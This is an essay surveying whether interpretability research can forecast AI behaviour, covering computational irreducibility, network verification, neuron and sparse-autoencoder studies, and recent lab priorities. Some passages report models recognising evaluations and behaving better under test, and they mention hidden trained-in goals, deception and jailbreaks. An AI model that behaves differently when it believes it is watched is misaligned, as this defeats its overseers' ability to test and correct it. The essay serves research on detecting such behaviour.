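Most replies to *The limited upside of interpretability* questioned whether predictions need to be exact. One reader, Erik, agreed that nobody will be able to predict in detail what a very capable AI will do without running it, but thought that studying its internals in detail could still allow coarse predictions. His example was AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. We can predict that it will win even though we can't predict its moves without running it. If researchers looked inside an unfamiliar network and found that it searched through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions, they could guess that it was good at chess before it had played a game.

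Another reader objected that the argument would apply equally to people, yet we routinely predict what colleagues will do from their goals, habits and knowledge, even though we can't simulate their brains. The post's author agreed, and said the main point was that such intentions are hard to identify from internal data alone. The author also expected deceptive intent to be a fine-grained property of a network's internals, and any model of it to be unreliable in untested environments.

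If goals and intentions allow useful predictions, irreducibility no longer rules out predicting an agent from its internals. The remaining objection is that researchers will find the relevant internal variables too slowly. That may be true, but it depends on how interpretability research progresses, and a theorem about computation can't settle it. The Human Brain Project is weak evidence for this objection because, as commenters noted, it may have failed through poor management and excessive ambition, and neural networks are much easier to study than brains.

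Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues more generally that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. Wolfram never defined "as many steps of computation" precisely, so Tabatabaei Ghomi examines several possible meanings. One is based on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No single algorithm can do this for every program and every input, but many separate algorithms might each give the right answer for a broad range of cases, and a scientist predicting one particular system doesn't need an algorithm that covers every case.

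Another meaning is based on how the work grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation, and we want to count them after *n* generations. We could add the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2^*n* − 1 additions, or double the total *n* times. We could also calculate 2^*n* by repeated squaring, which takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the logarithm of *n*. For 20 generations, the first method takes 1,048,575 additions and the second takes 20 doublings.

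If doubling were the fastest possible method, the process would be irreducible in this sense. But two programs whose work grows at the same rate can differ greatly in speed. If one takes a single operation per generation and the other takes a hundred, we can use the first to predict the second's result long before the second finishes. A process can therefore be irreducible in the technical sense and still be predictable in practice over any finite period. The rule-30 example above is an extreme case, because the short program and the language model go through the same rows using very different amounts of computation.

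In a third sense, a process is irreducible if predicting it is an NP-hard problem, one for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of towns. The difficulty usually lies in finding the exact answer, and there are fast methods for finding good routes. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that must cover every case, reach indefinitely far ahead or be perfectly precise. No science meets those standards. Weather forecasters, for example, grade their predictions with the Brier score because a forecast can be useful without being perfect.

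This shows that "unpredictable" doesn't follow from "irreducible", but it doesn't supply any predictions. For some questions, an approximate answer may be of little use. The center cell of a distant row in rule 30 is either black or white, and the best approximation anyone has is a probability of about 50%. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a network allows better approximations than that. For instance, cumulant propagation provides a shortcut for estimating the average outputs of wide random networks, but nobody has yet extended it to large trained ones.

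### Automata that become predictable at a coarser scale

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for useful approximations in Wolfram's 256 rules. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, which discards some of the information. They then searched for a new rule that would predict the coarse cells without any reference to the original ones. Let A be the original rule, B the new rule, C the coarse-graining and *s* any starting row. The new rule works if

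C(A^*N*(*s*)) = B(C(*s*))

Running the original rule for *N* steps and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step.

For example, Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded in coarse-graining rule 146, which makes a cell black when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and whose patterns look random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black, so black regions simply shrink.

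We can check by hand that under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row directly above them. A black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end per step, and no new stretch of three or more can form elsewhere. If the longest black stretch in the first row has 99 cells, no three neighboring cells will all be black after 49 steps. We can make this forecast with certainty and almost no work, without knowing the rest of the row, even though the individual cells may be as hard to predict as those of rule 30.

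Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they don't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Coarse-graining a rule doesn't always make it predictable, because the new rule can be as complicated as the old one.

Proven cases of irreducible behavior becoming predictable are rarer still. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld regard rule 110 as the only elementary rule with such a proof, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found a predictable but trivial coarse-graining of it. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can occur only in the first row. If a coarse cell is black when its block is 01010 and white otherwise, every coarse cell after the first row is white. They also built a less trivial example by running rules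 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells and ignoring rule 110. These cases show that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that it will have interesting ones.

A forecaster would need a summary of a network's activations to meet Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition too. Any two internal states with the same summary must lead to later states that also share a summary, or the omitted details will affect the forecast. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search through groupings of a few cells, but nobody can search through all possible summaries of thousands of activations. Interpretability could suggest which ones to try. Huang and colleagues' swap tests check part of this condition by copying one variable from one prompt to another and seeing whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

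A summary that works well for ordinary behavior may still omit whatever causes a rare failure. The post on interpretability quotes a comparison with a forest, where ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species but not which tree will fill a particular gap. Safety may depend on predicting the particular case. Rule 110 shows that it can sometimes be easy to prove that something will never happen, because a local reason excludes it, but proving that a network has no bad inputs is hard in general.

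### Proving something about every input

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. For example, the constraints might require the input to be between 0 and 1 and the output to exceed 10.

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check. That holds here because anyone can check a suspected bad input by running the network on it once. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

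To prove that the problem is this hard, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network computes "not *c*" as 1 − *c*, and it handles a clause with three terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ by calculating

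*y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

If all three terms are 0, *y* is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, *y* is 1. For example, when two are 1, *y* is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. The network then adds up the values of *y* for all the clauses. With 50 clauses, its output can reach 50 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

This network's designer knows what every unit does and can explain the whole mechanism in a paragraph, but may still be unable to say whether any input produces a 50. Understanding how a network works is therefore not always enough to predict its behavior on every input.

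The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case. No known method is fast on every network, but the hard ones may be networks that someone built to encode difficult puzzles. A network trained to recognize speech or steer an aircraft could be much easier to analyze. NP-completeness also doesn't prove that the worst case takes exponential time.

The difficulty also comes from asking about every input. Random tests quickly expose a network that fails often, but it is hard to rule out a single bad input when there are more inputs than anyone can try.

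Katz and colleagues tested how hard the problem is in practice on 45 networks from a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 ReLUs. A ReLU is either on or off, so a naive method might have to consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their program, Reluplex, first looks for a solution to the network's linear equations while ignoring the ReLUs. It then corrects the ReLUs that come out wrong, and considers the on and off cases separately only for those that keep coming out wrong. Often, after it had done this for about 10% of the ReLUs, the constraints determined the rest.

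| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one kind of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead, the network never reports that the way is clear | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days | 1,522,384 |
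| With a large vertical separation and a previous advice of "weak left", the network advises only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Found a counterexample | 11 hours | 116,697 |

Checking the first property took an average of about 1,240 case splits per network, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The program ran out of time on four networks for the second property, which shows that the difficulty remains. Katz and colleagues could prove that small changes to an input never greatly change the output only for one input at a time or for small networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

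Language models have millions of times more weights than these aircraft networks, and we can't learn from worst-case theory whether training makes them easy or hard to verify. A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows how to write "the model is deceiving its user" as a set of linear constraints on tokens and probabilities, whereas an engineer can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as limits on a few numbers.

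## Do the results favor the optimists or the skeptics about interpretability?

Some researchers expect to recognize deception by examining a model's internals, even without a mathematical definition of it. Others think large networks are too complicated for this to work well. The results so far favor the skeptics on whether anyone will soon fully explain a large network, but partial knowledge of a network's internals has already improved some predictions about it, which supports the optimists.

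### What the optimists expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, traces many of AI's risks to our ignorance of how models work. He argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behavior they did not intend, and that questioning a model is an unreliable way to detect deceit. He wants a "brain scan" for models that would be highly likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other flaws. He bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

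Such a scan would forecast what a model tends to do, but not its exact words. Amodei compares training to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener controls the general shape but can't predict exactly how the plant will grow. He also hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. This goal is far more ambitious because it covers every possible prompt. Questions about every possible input can be hard to answer even for someone who understands every part of a network, as with the one built from a 3-SAT puzzle.

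These hopes rest largely on a research program that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, began with image networks. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to recognizable things, such as cars or wheels, and traced the connections between them. One car neuron combines other visual evidence with signals from neurons that detect wheels below the body of the car. If this account is right, turning the picture upside down should weaken the neuron's response. Anthropic (2023) described the larger aim as understanding each component and how they interact, then reasoning about the whole network. If that worked for a language model, researchers could trace an unfamiliar question through the model's circuits and predict its answer.

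The program soon ran into neurons that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts that rarely occur together:

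dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), piano = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron stands for a single concept. The activations (−1, 1.74) look like a mixture, but they are exactly two units of "car".

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such combinations. It learns a long list of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, ... and approximates each set of activations *x* by adding up a few of them:

x̂ = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

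The amounts *f* can't be negative, and training minimizes

‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total amount of features used. In the example, one unit of "dog", three of "car" and one of "piano" also add up to (−1, 1.74), but that description has a penalty of 5λ, compared with 2λ for two units of "car".

Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

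### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the early circuits, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the early image network looked tangled because of ordinary flaws in its design. Cammarata retrained it with a better architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the new version were.

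Cammarata split each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, into two halves, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

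Many neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts seem to have accumulated related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons usually develop this way, a forecaster who knows what a neuron mainly detects could guess what else might activate it. This wouldn't work if networks combined unrelated concepts arbitrarily.

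Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel author John. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

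Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. If these findings hold widely, researchers could predict the effect of switching a neuron off. However, the measurements depend on the J-lens, a tool that averages the network's derivatives over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average.

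Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested predictions directly. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model then tried to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, using the description alone, and was right 95% of the time. They also removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They then used descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

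The newly written text is the best evidence of the three, because a description that only fitted old examples would probably not have produced it. The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag about 50 wrongly and only one correctly.

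Predicting what a neuron does is also not enough to predict what the model does. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than simply reading the prompt does. It also calls for tests on unusual inputs, where predictions would be most useful, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

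### How many neurons does a forecaster need?

Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons hardly matter for any given token. Their model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its blocks, or "experts", for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose.

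| Family | Size of models, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every neuron had a clear description, a person couldn't combine 286,000 descriptions to predict one token. A computer might, but it would have to deal with the errors in them. The findings about neurons are good evidence that the parts of a network are more readable than most researchers believed, but whether the descriptions can be combined to predict the whole model's behavior is still an open question.

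### Should we study networks like the weather?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, AI Frontiers, 2025) argue that researchers are studying neural networks at the wrong scale. Complex systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak connections, and scientists usually study them through higher-level patterns. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

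Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and use these patterns to measure or change a model's behavior. Persona vectors are one example.

Meteorology gives us a reason to choose the right scale, but not to give up on mechanisms. Although forecasters ignore individual molecules, they still calculate the weather from a mechanism, described by the equations for motion and heat.

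A liter of air holds roughly 3 × 10²² molecules of only a few kinds, so weather forecasters can ignore individual molecules and, for most purposes, use averages such as temperature and pressure. Neurons differ from one another much more than these molecules do. Switching off the neuron that adds "John" should affect different answers from switching off one that adds "Texas", and an average over both would hide this difference.

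Physicists also have equations that connect temperature, pressure and wind, so they can calculate how these quantities will change. Nobody has comparable equations for a model's honesty. Someone who measures an honesty score of 0.7 can't calculate what it will be a hundred tokens later.

The weather networks provide better support for the skeptics. In the toy weather system, ignoring the fast variables improved forecasts of the slow ones. So a coarse description can give better forecasts than a fuller one, if someone has found suitable variables.

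Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that a model often behaves much the same after losing entire layers, which suggests that individual parts explain little. But researchers who test such a model only on familiar inputs may miss important changes, as the ablations of the parentheses networks showed.

The best example of the top-down approach corrected a misleading safety test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved especially well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

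Anyone who relied on the original tests would have expected almost no misaligned behavior after release. The corrected rate isn't a precise forecast either, because the change only partially reduced the model's recognition of tests and may have had side effects. Still, the developers got a warning that ordinary testing had missed, and they needed very little understanding of how the model works to get it. Representation engineering doesn't always work so well. For example, activation-based forecasts of a fine-tuned model's favorite leader and place were poor.

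### Do short descriptions lose the edge cases?

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an advanced model can be described briefly enough for a person to understand. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, so the description would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they reason, developers could have built a far smaller model to begin with. Compression also tends to keep general rules and drop exceptions, and many risks lie in the exceptions.

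A complete account of a large language model probably can't be short, because the model stores more facts than a paragraph could include. The model's size alone doesn't prove this, since a network can be much larger than its task requires, as the clock network shows.

Researchers can forecast one behavior without a complete account of the model. Google DeepMind gives the example of a claim that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If the claim is true, removing this direction should make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In a model with eight billion weights and 4,096 numbers in each set of activations, the direction also has 4,096 numbers, or about one for every two million weights. Those numbers contain almost nothing about how the model translates French or writes code, but the forecast doesn't require that information.

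A short description can cover exceptions, as in the Alignment Research Center's account of the rare errors in a network that compares two numbers. It is harder to tell whether a description has left out a second cause of the same behavior. The circuits for the gift-giving task, for instance, missed most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that simplified accounts often leave out the causes of mistakes.

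Standard measures can understate this loss in performance. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) wrote that replacing a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Many papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, although improving the loss takes much more compute as the loss falls. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed in a reply but noted that converting a loss into compute is difficult.

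The same applies to the 2.9% increase in loss from removing weak neuron activations. If the original loss is 2.0, the increase is about 0.058. Under the invented scaling law from the earlier loss-forecasting example, this is equivalent to training with about a fifth of the compute.

An average also doesn't show where the damage occurred. The increase of 0.058 could mean that every token became slightly harder to predict, or that the loss rose by 5.8 on one token in 100, which would make the correct token about 330 (e^5.8) times less probable there. In the second case, the description would be nearly perfect for most tokens but useless for the other 1%.

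### The record of sparse autoencoders

The remaining argument against mechanistic interpretability is that its methods have a poor record. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and review a decade of disappointments. For instance, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, hardly changed when researchers randomized some of its layers. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task. The neurons they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

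Sparse autoencoders are the most important case, because researchers invested so much in them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether the method helps detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the raw activations. They had expected a classifier based on a few understandable features to cope better with prompts unlike those in the training data, but the linear probes did better on them.

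Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which focused on conditions that are difficult for ordinary probes. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on a single data set, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve on the simpler methods alone. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

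Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose correct features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the right features, just as you can describe every point on a map by its distance northeast and southeast instead of north and east.

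*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard analyses of MRI scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. An explanation that would fit an untrained network equally well can't help anyone predict what a network has learned. The salmon study is also a caution about the "MRI for AI" that Amodei hopes to see.

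These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something researchers can already describe and label. They are weaker evidence against studying a network's internals at all, since the linear probes that outperformed them also use the network's activations.

Interpretability tools do better when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Google DeepMind credits sparse autoencoders with helping find a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and with revealing that models plan ahead in ways nobody had asked for. Work on neurons shows a similar pattern. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in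 fine-tuned models.

A newer method translates activations directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines.

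Training rewards these descriptions only for allowing accurate reconstruction, so they may be fluent but wrong. The researchers checked their findings with other methods. Even so, it is no longer fair to call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Several recent successes come from methods that treat activations as a whole, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended than to tracing circuits neuron by neuron.

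### What the laboratories gave up

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind described its turn to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a concrete problem and trying the simplest methods first. The team said it was disappointed with progress toward complete explanations, including its own. The goal still seemed remote to the team because sparse autoencoders leave substantial errors that show no sign of disappearing, networks compensate when researchers remove a part, and modern models work through long texts and use outside tools.

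But the team still called the search for complete explanations one bet among several and asked people to judge it by its practical results. It did not conclude that such explanations are impossible or that researchers should stop looking for them. It also kept prediction as a test of understanding. One of its suggested tasks is to find the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, which requires a hypothesis about why the model acts that way.

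Anthropic's team also changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how networks work, but now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Another is the growing need to investigate real incidents, such as models carrying out cyberattacks on real systems.

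Lindsey concedes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team's tools for translating activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defense. This makes the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems look ambitious. Amodei bet on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which puts the deadline between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

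One reason the update gives for needing interpretability is to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, so the change of priorities doesn't show that Lindsey has given up on forecasting. The update also attributes the change partly to urgent demand, so the change is not simply an admission that the older research had failed.

### Which predictions are worth having?

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts, so new results could change the minds of reasonable people on either side. Researchers can test whether descriptions of neurons still work on gibberish and jailbreaks, and whether the number of neurons needed per token keeps rising in larger models. The group that counted the neurons also plans a labeling study to check Cammarata's figure of 90%.

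Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations with different goals. A developer releasing a model next month may want any warning that ordinary tests have missed. Someone hoping to prove that a future model will never deceive its users needs much stronger predictions, and may reasonably support research that takes decades. Google DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years, and says that people with different goals or much longer timelines may not share its urgency.

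*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* takes a position between the optimists and the skeptics. It recommends using internal methods alongside behavioral tests because neither is highly reliable alone. Suppose a behavioral test misses 20% of dangerous models and an internal test misses 30%. If their failures are independent, using both will miss only 6%. If every dangerous model that passes the behavioral test also passes the internal one, the two together will still miss 20%. Most developers would want to know which case is closer to the truth, but even a 6% miss rate is far too high for anyone who needs a guarantee.
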